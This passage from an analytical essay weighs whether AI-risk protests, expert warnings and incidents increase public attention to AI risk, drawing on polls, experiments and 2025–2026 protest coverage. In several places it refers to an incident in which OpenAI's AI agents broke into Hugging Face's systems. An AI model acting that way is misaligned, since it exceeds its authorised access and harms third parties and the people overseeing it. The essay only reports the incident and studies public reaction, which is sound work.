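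The finding that tone made no difference also has limits. The study measured what people usually read, not which articles they saw. It compared heavy readers with light ones, or readers of gloomy newspapers with readers of cheerful ones. If every outlet carried the pause letter and people discussed it at work, everyone's views might have shifted together, and this comparison would have missed it. The researchers also asked about ChatGPT, not extinction, and did not ask how much priority AI should have.

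### What more attention could still change

If about six in ten Americans agree that AI could endanger humanity both before and after a summer of alarming news, more such stories are unlikely to convince many more people. Stable belief is evidence against one version of the claim, often assumed by supporters of protest, that AI risk lacks attention and that people would demand action if they heard more about it. The public heard much of the summer's news. In September 2026, 69 percent said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.

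Most people already favour what moderate campaigners ask for. In the same September poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. In the October poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Congress had still not agreed on a law, so a lack of public agreement is probably not the main obstacle.

The flat figures do less to undermine the claim that AI risk lacks priority. Protesters who block a road may want people who half-believe in a danger to treat it as urgent, rather than to tell drivers anything new. With AI risk in eleventh place, its priority could still rise considerably. These polls do not show whether coverage of a blockade would make people see it as more urgent.

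Coverage may also have kept belief from falling. Millions of people use AI every day without coming to harm, and in time they might have stopped worrying about it. If the warnings of 2026 offset this, they had a positive effect even though the percentage did not move. The polls cannot rule this out, but the claim needs other evidence, because the same argument could be used to defend any campaign that appeared to have no effect.

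### Why polls cannot isolate one letter or protest

The 14-point rise in concern that Pew measured took place over nearly eight months. Those months included everything from GPT-4's release to the extinction statement, as well as the spread of chatbots into offices and schools, and we can't tell from the survey figures alone how much each contributed.

Pew could have missed a strong effect from a letter. Suppose the pause letter raised concern by 5 points at the end of March 2023. Pew's interviews began on 31 July, almost 18 weeks later. By then, 0.8 points would remain if the effect faded by 10 percent a week, and practically nothing if it faded by 30 percent a week.

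Sampling error is a bigger problem for protests. When about half of people give a certain answer, a change between two polls of *n* people each has a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*)

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of nearly 4 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the rise could easily be due to chance, even though Coxon and Amodei had both made headlines between the two polls.

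If one adult in 20 hears about a blockade, and a tenth of those people become more concerned as a result, concern rises by half a percentage point. Each poll would need about 77,000 respondents for a change that small to exceed the margin of error, and it would still be unclear whether the blockade or something else that week had caused it.

Better-timed surveys would help measure how large events affect public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July, using the same core questions. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI published its statement on the Hugging Face break-in. A third survey in late July could have measured opinion less than a week after the disclosure, leaving little time for other news to affect the answers.

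If a survey is under way when news breaks, researchers can also compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after. They have to allow for differences between people who reply on the first day and people who need three reminders. This method suits an event that nearly everyone hears about at once. Most of the "after" group would never have heard of a protest of 40 people outside an office. Asking respondents whether they had heard of it would not solve the problem, because those who had would mostly be people already following AI.

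## Experiments with warnings, messengers and protest

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single letter or protest, which polls can't do. If researchers choose at random who reads a warning and who doesn't, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a clear difference in their later answers is an effect of the warning.

Several tests of AI warnings have no comparison group. The researchers question people, show them a warning, and question them again. This is better than comparing two national polls, since little else changes in a few minutes. But someone who reads an article about extinction and then sees the same question about it again can guess what answer the researchers expect. Without a second group that read something else, it is hard to tell whether the article persuaded people or they gave the answer they thought was expected.

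### Warnings of extinction

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, tested seven articles and videos about AI on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Before and after, participants ranked three events they thought could cause human extinction within a century. AI rose in the rankings of 52 percent of those who saw an item from *The Economist*, compared with about 30 percent of those who saw either of two items from Fox News. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

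This was a before-and-after study, so some of the rise may be due to guessing. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect, since over 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. But the items also differed in length, argument and speaker. With only 50 people per item, even the gap between CNN's 48 percent and Fox's 30 percent could be chance. The Fox article reported a warning from an AI "godfather", so a distinguished speaker did not guarantee a large effect.

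The study also recorded how many people thought of AI before seeing any of its material. The share rose by 78 percent, from 6.9 percent in a first round in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory mistakenly gives the increase as 178 percent and attributes it to news about ChatGPT, though the pause letter had also come out by then.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments testing the complaint that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms already happening. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, while others read the same number about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A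 control group read nothing.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was inconsistent:

- In the first experiment, participants who read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points *more* capable of causing immediate harm. The third found a smaller rise that was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.
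- In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points *lower* on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the same correction. This effect did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger.

Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. Whatever they read, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

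This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence against the critics of the pause letter, who complained partly about space on front pages and time in hearings. Space and time are limited, but a participant can give both dangers the top score. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the dangers, which is closer to measuring priority, but their main results are about the ratings.

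*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines a much longer warning. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

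The second survey repeated the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of two or three people. Only about six of the 89 had not agreed at the start, so there was little room for an increase. Strong agreement had more room and rose from 73 to 85 percent. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

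The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. In a national poll in 2023, 70 percent of voters agreed with the same statement. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the reported rise is too large. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may also have felt social pressure to report more worry, although the polling was anonymous. Respondents also did not have to weigh extinction against other priorities.

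In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), participants did have to choose, but between messages rather than issues. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

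Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for doing so. The theme came last, but a message about it could be less compelling than one about children and still make AI a higher priority than no message would. They also measured preferences rather than actions such as signing petitions or sending letters.

### Who gives the warning

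If elite statements draw attention because of who makes them, the same warning should have more effect from some people than from others. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly varied the messenger. Their 2,142 American participants read that AI was good or bad for the environment, according to either a scientist or a news outlet, except for a control group that read neither claim.

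The content of the message strongly affected people's view of AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered that view by 30.4 points when it came from the news outlet and 28.4 when it came from the scientist. The positive message raised it by 20.7 and 20.4 points, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, which was how much people preferred a refrigerator with AI.

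It may still matter whether Hinton or an unknown blogger gives a warning. Both versions in this experiment rested on scientific authority, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. Neither messenger was famous, had resigned over the issue or was criticising a product of their own. The subject was also electricity use, not extinction. However, the negative message made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general, by 10.5 points, so a warning about one kind of harm can affect how people see others.

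A less rigorous study compares well-known messengers with an actual event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which liberals and conservatives responded to a script about AI risk. In late July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

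This fits the difference between an event that reveals harm and a statement that asserts it. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it gives no figure for the effect. In August, Engagious also admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. News coverage in the weeks between the rounds is a less likely explanation, because most participants had not heard of the break-in.

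AI scientists' expertise may also carry less weight than that of scientists in other fields. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. This perception could lead people to discount an AI researcher's warning, but it could equally lead them to believe it, since it would confirm what they already suspected.

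*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports a much more realistic experiment with legislators. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or only background on the organisation, then counted who clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it.

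Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent relative to the background email, and stories increased it by 34 percent. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, for example, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers concluded that expert information and stories were equally effective. Legislators also responded equally to emails about ethics and about technological competition.

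The offices could have deleted the email, so the results measure attention, which hardly any other experiment on AI messages does. But the think tank sent every email, so the experiment compares kinds of content, not messengers. It doesn't show whether an email signed by Altman would have done better, or whether staff would have opened one about extinction.

### Protest and the groups beside it

Most experiments on radical protest measure its effect on support for people or policies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one on animal rights and one on the climate, with 2,772 people in total. They tested whether a group with extreme tactics helps or harms a milder group in the same movement.

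Participants first read about a group with either moderate or radical aims and either moderate or radical tactics, chosen at random. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the second group was higher when the first had used radical tactics, probably because participants saw the second group as less radical by contrast. In the climate experiment, average support for the second group rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to act on its behalf rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Radical aims in the first group made little difference.

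Support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderate group. The tactics had no measurable effect on support for the wider cause.

Simpson and colleagues point out that reading about the two groups in quick succession may lead people to contrast them. If people heard of them weeks apart, they might judge the moderate group by the radical one's behaviour. The radical tactics were also harsher than disruption as defined here. In the climate experiment, activists damaged property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, so the results may not apply to people sitting in front of an AI company's door.

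Social Change Lab used a survey to look for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for five days by climbing onto the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov questioned a representative sample just before the campaign and again in the following week, and 1,415 people answered both times.

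| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Just Stop Oil | 87% | 92% |
| Supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate group | 50.3% | 52.9% |

People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies rose too, but not especially among those people. The link between increased awareness and increased policy support was slightly negative, though chance could explain it.

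Nobody controlled who heard about the blockade, and COP27, the UN climate conference, was under way at the same time. Social Change Lab attributes the rise in support for climate policies to the conference. It argues that the conference can't explain the link with Friends of the Earth, because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil would then also have been linked to support for climate policies. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since people who happened to follow more news that fortnight could have heard more about both groups. The first survey may also have made people notice Just Stop Oil and compare it with Friends of the Earth.

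The effect, if real, is on support for a moderate group rather than on attention. The five-point rise in awareness is closer to a rise in attention, but people became more aware of Just Stop Oil, not necessarily of climate change.

Other experiments have mixed results on whether radical protest helps or harms the issue itself. In one described in Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, support for the activists fell, but extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act on it, than moderate protests did. An article in The Conversation reported that lower support for protesters did not change support for their demands on racial justice, abortion rights or the climate. But Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests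 could worsen attitudes towards animals in the short term. The group's later research suggests that this backlash does not last.

People report more negative reactions to protest than most of these experiments showed. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 percent said that disruptive protest lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, while 40 percent said it made no difference. The experiments are better evidence, because someone asked about a blockade may use the question to express annoyance with the protesters. But none of the experiments concerns AI, and people have had decades to form views on the climate that a blockade is unlikely to change.

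### Why forced exposure can't measure attention

In most of these studies, participants had little choice about seeing the message, a design researchers call forced exposure. It works well for measuring how a message affects readers, but it can't show whether anyone would have read the message otherwise.

| Study | Random assignment? | Could people miss the message? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
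| Existential Risk Observatory | No | No | Ranking of extinction causes, concern |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No | Ratings of risks |
| Kestin and Soares | No | They chose to attend | Estimated risk, agreement |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Only of which messages appeared together | No | Preference between messages |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | No | Beliefs, policy support |
| Engagious | No | No | Reactions to a script |
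| *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* | Yes | Yes | Clicks, webinar attendance |
| Simpson and colleagues | Yes | No | Support for a moderate group |
| Social Change Lab, M25 survey | No | Yes | Support for a moderate group |

The effect of a message on the whole public depends on two quantities:

effect on the public = share who notice × average effect on those who notice

If half the country hears an elite warning and 2 percent of those people newly treat AI as a top issue, the warning raises the national share who do so by 1 percentage point. If only 2 percent of the country hears about a blockade, but 10 percent of those people respond that way, the blockade raises it by 0.2 points. A forced-exposure experiment would find the blockade five times as effective as the warning, even though its national effect would be only a fifth as large.

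An experiment that gives participants a protest to read about doesn't test whether the protest would get into the news, and most of the Brussels protests Wouters studied did not. The focus groups had a similar limitation, because a moderator told participants about the Hugging Face break-in. Many were horrified, but most had not heard of it before, despite weeks of news coverage.

Trippenbach and colleagues write that appeals about distant threats "struggle to capture attention", but their method could not have shown this because it put each message on each respondent's screen, about three times on average.

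The people who notice a message may also differ from the people it would affect most. At Harvard, 60 percent of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, compared with 22 percent of those who had heard a great deal. But only 16 of the 89 people had heard little or nothing before. An experiment that recruited newcomers to hear the same talk would probably find a larger effect than a public lecture can have, since few newcomers come to lectures.

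Forced exposure can also understate the effect of protest. A participant reads one paragraph and answers within minutes, whereas people may see a real blockade on the news for several days and argue about it with friends.

### Crossing an incident, a warning and a protest

None of these experiments shows what a protest adds when people have already heard about an incident or a warning. Researchers could test this by independently including or omitting each of three stories, which gives eight conditions. The stories would cover an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, a warning from scientists or company heads, and a disruptive protest.

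Each participant would see a page resembling a news site, with a dozen headlines, and spend ten minutes reading whatever they liked. An unrelated story would replace any missing AI story, so that every page had the same number of headlines. The researchers would record which stories participants opened, then ask them to rank a dozen national issues by importance. They would ask whether AI is dangerous only after the ranking, to avoid reminding participants of the subject beforehand.

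Here are invented results, showing the percentage of participants who put AI among their top three issues:

| Other AI stories on the page | Without the protest | With the protest | Added by the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Warning | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Incident | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Incident and warning | 13 | 14 | 1 |

These numbers would support saturation, because the protest adds less when the page has more other AI news. If the effect were conditional, the protest would add more after an incident.

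The record of which stories participants opened would help explain the result. If they opened the protest story instead of the one about the warning, the protest would be competing with the scientists for readers. If they opened both, the protest would be drawing more attention to the subject.

The researchers would have to compare everyone whose page included the protest story with everyone whose page didn't, whether or not they opened it, because comparing only those who opened it would undo the randomisation.

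If about 10 percent of people put AI in their top three, the experiment would need roughly 3,100 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a protest adds 3 percentage points on average. Detecting that a protest adds 3 points more without an incident than with one would take four times as many participants, about 12,500. That is slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

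This design would still leave out the editors who decide whether a protest gets a headline. It would also miss slower effects. Elmore, for example, suggests that campaigning prepares people to understand a later incident. Researchers could test that by showing participants the protest story first and the incident two weeks later.

Surveys before and after a real protest would cover some of what the experiment misses. Social Change Lab knew when the M25 campaign would start, so it could question people three days earlier. Researchers could do the same before an AI blockade and ask people to rank issues as well as groups. This would only work if the blockade were far more prominent than most AI protests have been.

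## AI protests in quiet and crowded news periods

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Before then, protesters had no comparable incident to cite. Afterwards, they could cite the break-in, but they also had to compete for coverage with some of the most alarming AI news up to that point. If protests add less attention when attention is already high, those held after the disclosure should have drawn less attention than similar earlier ones.

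The months before the break-in were quiet only by comparison, since AI products and layoffs were in the news throughout. Organisers also tend to choose dates when reporters are already thinking about AI, so some of the attention their protests get would have gone to AI anyway. In May 2024, PauseAI held protests the week before a government summit on AI in Seoul, though only about 20 people came in London, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). In March 2026, a small crowd chanted against a "robot war" outside OpenAI while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, as Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported.

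### Radical action before the break-in

Before September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI chained shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* mentioned the blockade in one sentence, adding that he was awaiting trial. The rest of the article covered his next protest, a hunger strike.

That September, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing the most advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly not to release new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to pause. Neither man blocked an entrance, so these protests were radical action but not disruption.

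Both men had spoken to *Business Insider*, and the Indian newspaper relayed their demands. The British magazine *Dazed* sent a writer to meet the London strikers. Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, began with the uncertainty about where AI is heading and the possibility of catastrophe, so the feature covered the risk as well as the hunger strike.

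Trazzi was frustrated by a short PauseAI protest and wanted something harder to ignore. He told Transformer that pressuring a company meant getting immediate attention and coming back every day. A hunger strike suits this aim because it becomes more serious each day, while a blockade usually ends within hours. Trazzi's strike lasted a week. Reichstadter's lasted 30 days, and the companies did not respond, according to UnHerd (2026).

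The two hunger strikes show that a few people could get international coverage of AI risk without a recent accident, but not how many other hunger strikers reporters ignored. Transformer also mentioned strikers in India, who are much less well known.

### Lawful marches before and after

The marches are easier to compare because reporters usually estimate the size of the crowd.

| March or rally | People |
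|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | 200 to 400 |
| San Francisco, 14 November 2026 | About 150 |
| London, November 2026 | "Hundreds" |

Turnout in London had grown roughly tenfold before the break-in. The February march was the first big event for Pull the Plug, a new British group that organised it with PauseAI. Pull the Plug put attendance at 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Marchers talked about data centres, water, stolen artwork and, in some cases, extinction. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had dominated the headlines that week, but the marchers the reporter asked about it had not been following it, so it was not their reason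 for coming.

The San Francisco march on 11 July took place while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face, ten days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, relaying the *San Francisco Chronicle*, focused on the marchers' calls for regulation and a pause. Financial Express (2026) put the crowd at about 400 and tied the march to layoffs, ending by reporting that more than 120,000 technology jobs had been lost. The organisers' only demand was that every major AI company commit to pausing if the others did, but marchers also cited job cuts, rising rents and environmental harm alongside existential risk.

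By November, reporters had other news to connect with a march. Yeni Şafak carried a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu that quoted three people at the London march, who all spoke of extinction or loss of control. The article then summarised the four-month-old Hugging Face break-in and a warning from a UN scientific panel. This is one way a protest's effect could depend on other news, since the march gave the agency a reason to return to the break-in. But PauseAI UK had organised this march without Pull the Plug, which may explain why the people quoted were so concerned about extinction.

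Events may have changed what the coverage said, but they did not clearly increase the crowds. The November rally in San Francisco was smaller than the July march, despite the events in between. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, which carried an AFP report, reported that the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities and timed them to precede a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. More people may have protested in more places, but nobody seems to have added up the attendance.

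### Pull the Plug's interruptions

Unlike PauseAI, Pull the Plug uses disruption. In September 2026, one of its members stood on a chair at a packed AI conference in London and gave a speech. The speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and *The Washington Post* covered it.

Her speech drew heavily on recent news. According to *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, a Turkish report, she said people were frightened to hear of a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years. This is close to the estimate Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave after Coxon resigned. She also reminded the audience of the Hugging Face attack and argued that the men in charge of AI were incompetent at best. She then spoke about drought caused by data centres and about regulation until staff removed her.

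Without the break-in and the insiders' warnings, the protester who shouted at investors from a chair would have needed a different speech. That speech might have done just as well, since such an outburst is entertaining regardless of what else is in the news. Many of the people who liked the video had probably already heard about the break-in. If so, the interruption may have given them a way to express alarm rather than making them think about AI for the first time.

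A few weeks later, four members of the group went to a technology dinner at a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Two unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" while another filmed, and hotel guests watched them being wrestled out. The slogans gave no reason to fear AI. *The Guardian* covered the protest in a long article about the movement's growth, which opened with the activists planning it in a bar. The newspaper had probably arranged to follow them, so the article is poor evidence that the protest alone would have attracted a reporter.

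The two interruptions happened within weeks of each other, when AI news was similarly crowded, but only one spread widely. The content of a protest may therefore matter as much as its timing.

### A blockade on the day of a record share sale

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest initial public offering on record. Protesters rallied lawfully outside its headquarters that morning against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. The speakers included Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI over safety. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, took them to a station and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

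Local outlets put the arrests in their headlines. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) named Reichstadter among the four people arrested. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also opened with the arrests, then described the protesters' fear that AI could threaten humanity and explained their call to ban RSI. Readers who came for the arrests would have learned why the protesters were there.

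Outlets further away paid much less attention to the blockade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* led with the dangers of RSI and Coxon's call for a ban, and mentioned the blockade only after quoting him and Kokotajlo. Africanews' *US* (2026) reported the rally's chants and demands but not the blockade or the arrests. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, a summary of a *Guardian* report, did not mention the blockade either, but its crowd estimate of three dozen was for 11:00, an hour before the blockade began, so the *Guardian* reporter may have filed too early to include it.

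These stories suggest that the rally would have received international coverage without the blockade, and that the blockade mainly affected local headlines. The rally's effect on coverage is hard to separate from Coxon's. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), another AFP story, was an interview with Coxon in front of the protesters. AFP might have interviewed him on the day of the share sale even without a rally, but the rally gave its reporter a place to find him.

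Stop AI had also protested outside the same headquarters two days earlier, without a reported blockade. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) was a short item that quoted the group singing about privacy, then moved to an economist's view of how the share sale would affect housing. Coverage of the blockade was more prominent and included more about AI risk. But the second protest also had a famous former employee and a larger crowd, and it took place on the day of a record share sale, so the difference can't all be attributed to the blockade.

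Anthropic had told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a reporter covering the share sale could mention extinction by quoting the company's own documents.

### A second hunger strike outside Anthropic

Four days after the share sale, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same headquarters. His strike is the closest match to a protest from before the break-in, since Reichstadter had gone on hunger strike against the same company 14 months earlier.

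Callender got coverage quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* called AI protests "frequent" and doubted that he would change any chief executive's mind, but it mostly explained RSI and why people disagree about it. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that he had listed eight conditions and would stop if any one was met. One was that the company warn that "AI might kill everyone". Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, credited Tom's Hardware with finding the story and added that several people had joined Callender in skipping Thanksgiving dinner.

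By the tenth day, Pho (2026) was asking in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures. The article contrasted the movement's urgency with its reluctance to take such measures, which made the protesters' tactics part of the story.

A hunger strike could still get into the news in a crowded period, and the articles explained the danger. Nothing suggests that Callender drew far more coverage than Reichstadter and Trazzi had in 2025. The similar coverage fits the additive possibility, but it could also hide two opposing effects. By late 2026, reporters may have been more interested in AI risk but less interested in hunger strikes because they had seen one before.

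### Coverage of threats and protesters

Some stories about AI protest contain little about AI risk. When OpenAI went into lockdown in November 2025 after an activist's alleged threat, news stories covered whether its employees were safe. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, Fortune examined PauseAI and Stop AI because both faced questions afterwards. It quoted one person who feared that apocalyptic talk about AI could radicalise anxious young followers, and the extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano, who warned against confusing violent groups with campaigners for regulation.

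Someone could read all this coverage without learning why anybody thinks AI is dangerous, but a search for "Stop AI" or "AI protest" would find it. Both incidents happened before the break-in, so a simple count would attribute attention drawn by a threat or an attack to nonviolent protest in the quiet period.

Even a peaceful march may not draw more attention to the risk of extinction from AI. Pull the Plug planned a national march in London for 5 December 2026. Its web page, *Let People Control AI*, invited people concerned about misinformation, surveillance, data centres and copyright. Coverage of those concerns would count as attention to harm from AI but not to losing control of it.

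### PauseAI's sign-ups

The most useful figures on how news affects protest come from the same *Guardian* article, published in early October 2026. The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted it, and the Croatian article *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on srednja.hr, credits *The Guardian* for the sign-up figures. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the break-in. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly 14 times the level before the break-in.

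The order of events suggests that attention led to protest. PauseAI could not have caused OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the first increase was either a response to the news or part of growth already under way. Such growth would hardly explain a jump from about 100 to 681. Emma, a bartender who was among the activists at the Nvidia dinner, said she had become alarmed over the summer, first by the break-in and then by Coxon, before joining Pull the Plug.

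Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said that handing out flyers outside a London underground station had never been so easy as it was after the events, because someone came to talk every few minutes. They mostly raised AI in schools and offices, though younger people were more likely to mention AI killing everyone. His experience supports the idea that the effect of campaigning on recruitment depends on recent events, since an hour of campaigning produced more conversations after them than before.

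PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin during the week of Coxon's warning may also have drawn volunteers, but the weekly total of 681 sign-ups cannot show how many. Coverage of the protests may also have kept the warning in the news for longer, and alarmed readers could join PauseAI only because earlier campaigners had built it. PauseAI could estimate how many volunteers the protests recruited by comparing daily sign-ups in the three cities with those in cities that had no protest. Sign-ups before Coxon's post on 8 September would show whether the rise had already begun.

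Sign-ups are also a limited measure of protest. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, so 681 people would average about 40 per country, and filling in a form takes much less effort than marching. This may be why the surge didn't produce obviously larger crowds in November. Some campaigns against AI also grow for reasons other than frightening news. Action to Protect Rural Scotland's supporter list rose from 400 to 4,000 while developers were planning at least 21 data centres in Scotland.

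### How to compare the number of stories

Nobody appears to have published a count that compares coverage of an AI protest, a statement and an incident over equal periods. Social media figures are a poor substitute because they don't measure newspaper coverage, and the available figures are for different things. Coxon's resignation post had more than 125 million views, while the conference speech had 153,000 likes. If one viewer in 100 pressed "like", the speech had about 15 million views, roughly an eighth of Coxon's, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

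A researcher with access to a news archive could make a fairer comparison. Each search below covers seven days, so it includes every day of the week once.

| Item | Dates in 2026 | Search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Protest: blockade of Anthropic | 19–25 November | Anthropic AND protest* AND (block* OR arrest*) |
| Statement: Coxon's warning | 8–14 September | Coxon AND (Anthropic OR OpenAI) |
| Incident: Hugging Face break-in | 21–27 July | "Hugging Face" AND OpenAI AND (hack* OR breach* OR attack*) |

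The asterisks match different endings, such as "blocked" and "blockade". The researcher would use the same outlets each time and have people read a sample of the stories and record whether each is mainly about AI risk, the protesters, violence or business. They would also need to record mentions of Coxon's resignation, since a story can mention it without being mainly about it.

Albeu's *Protestë në Londër për frenimin e IA-së së avancuar* reproduced the Anadolu report on the November march in Albanian, with the same three marchers and the same background on Hugging Face. Counting both versions is reasonable when measuring how many readers the news could reach, but they should count as one when measuring how many newsrooms decided to cover the march themselves.

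These searches would show how often the media mentioned each item, but not how much attention to AI risk it added. To estimate that, the researcher would also count all stories that contain "AI" and terms such as "extinction", "superintelligence" or "existential risk", then subtract the number expected without the item.

The weeks before the incident could provide the expected number of stories for July. For the blockade, the preceding weeks would be a misleading baseline, because the share sale would have increased coverage of Anthropic anyway. Comparing stories published before and after the sit-in began at noon would partly solve this, though other news that afternoon could still affect the result. September is also difficult, because Amodei published his essay on pacing AI four days after Coxon's post.

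The best pair for comparing quiet and crowded periods would be the first seven days of each hunger strike outside Anthropic. The tactic and the target were the same, so a large difference in added stories would be more informative than the difference between a march and a blockade. But one pair would not show whether reporters were responding to the news period or to the men on strike.

Seven days is also too short to capture everything a blockade leads to. In August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance. *The Guardian* described her as the first anti-AI protester believed to have been jailed for direct action. Her sentence gave reporters a second event to cover long after the blockade had ended.

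### Which of the three possibilities fits best

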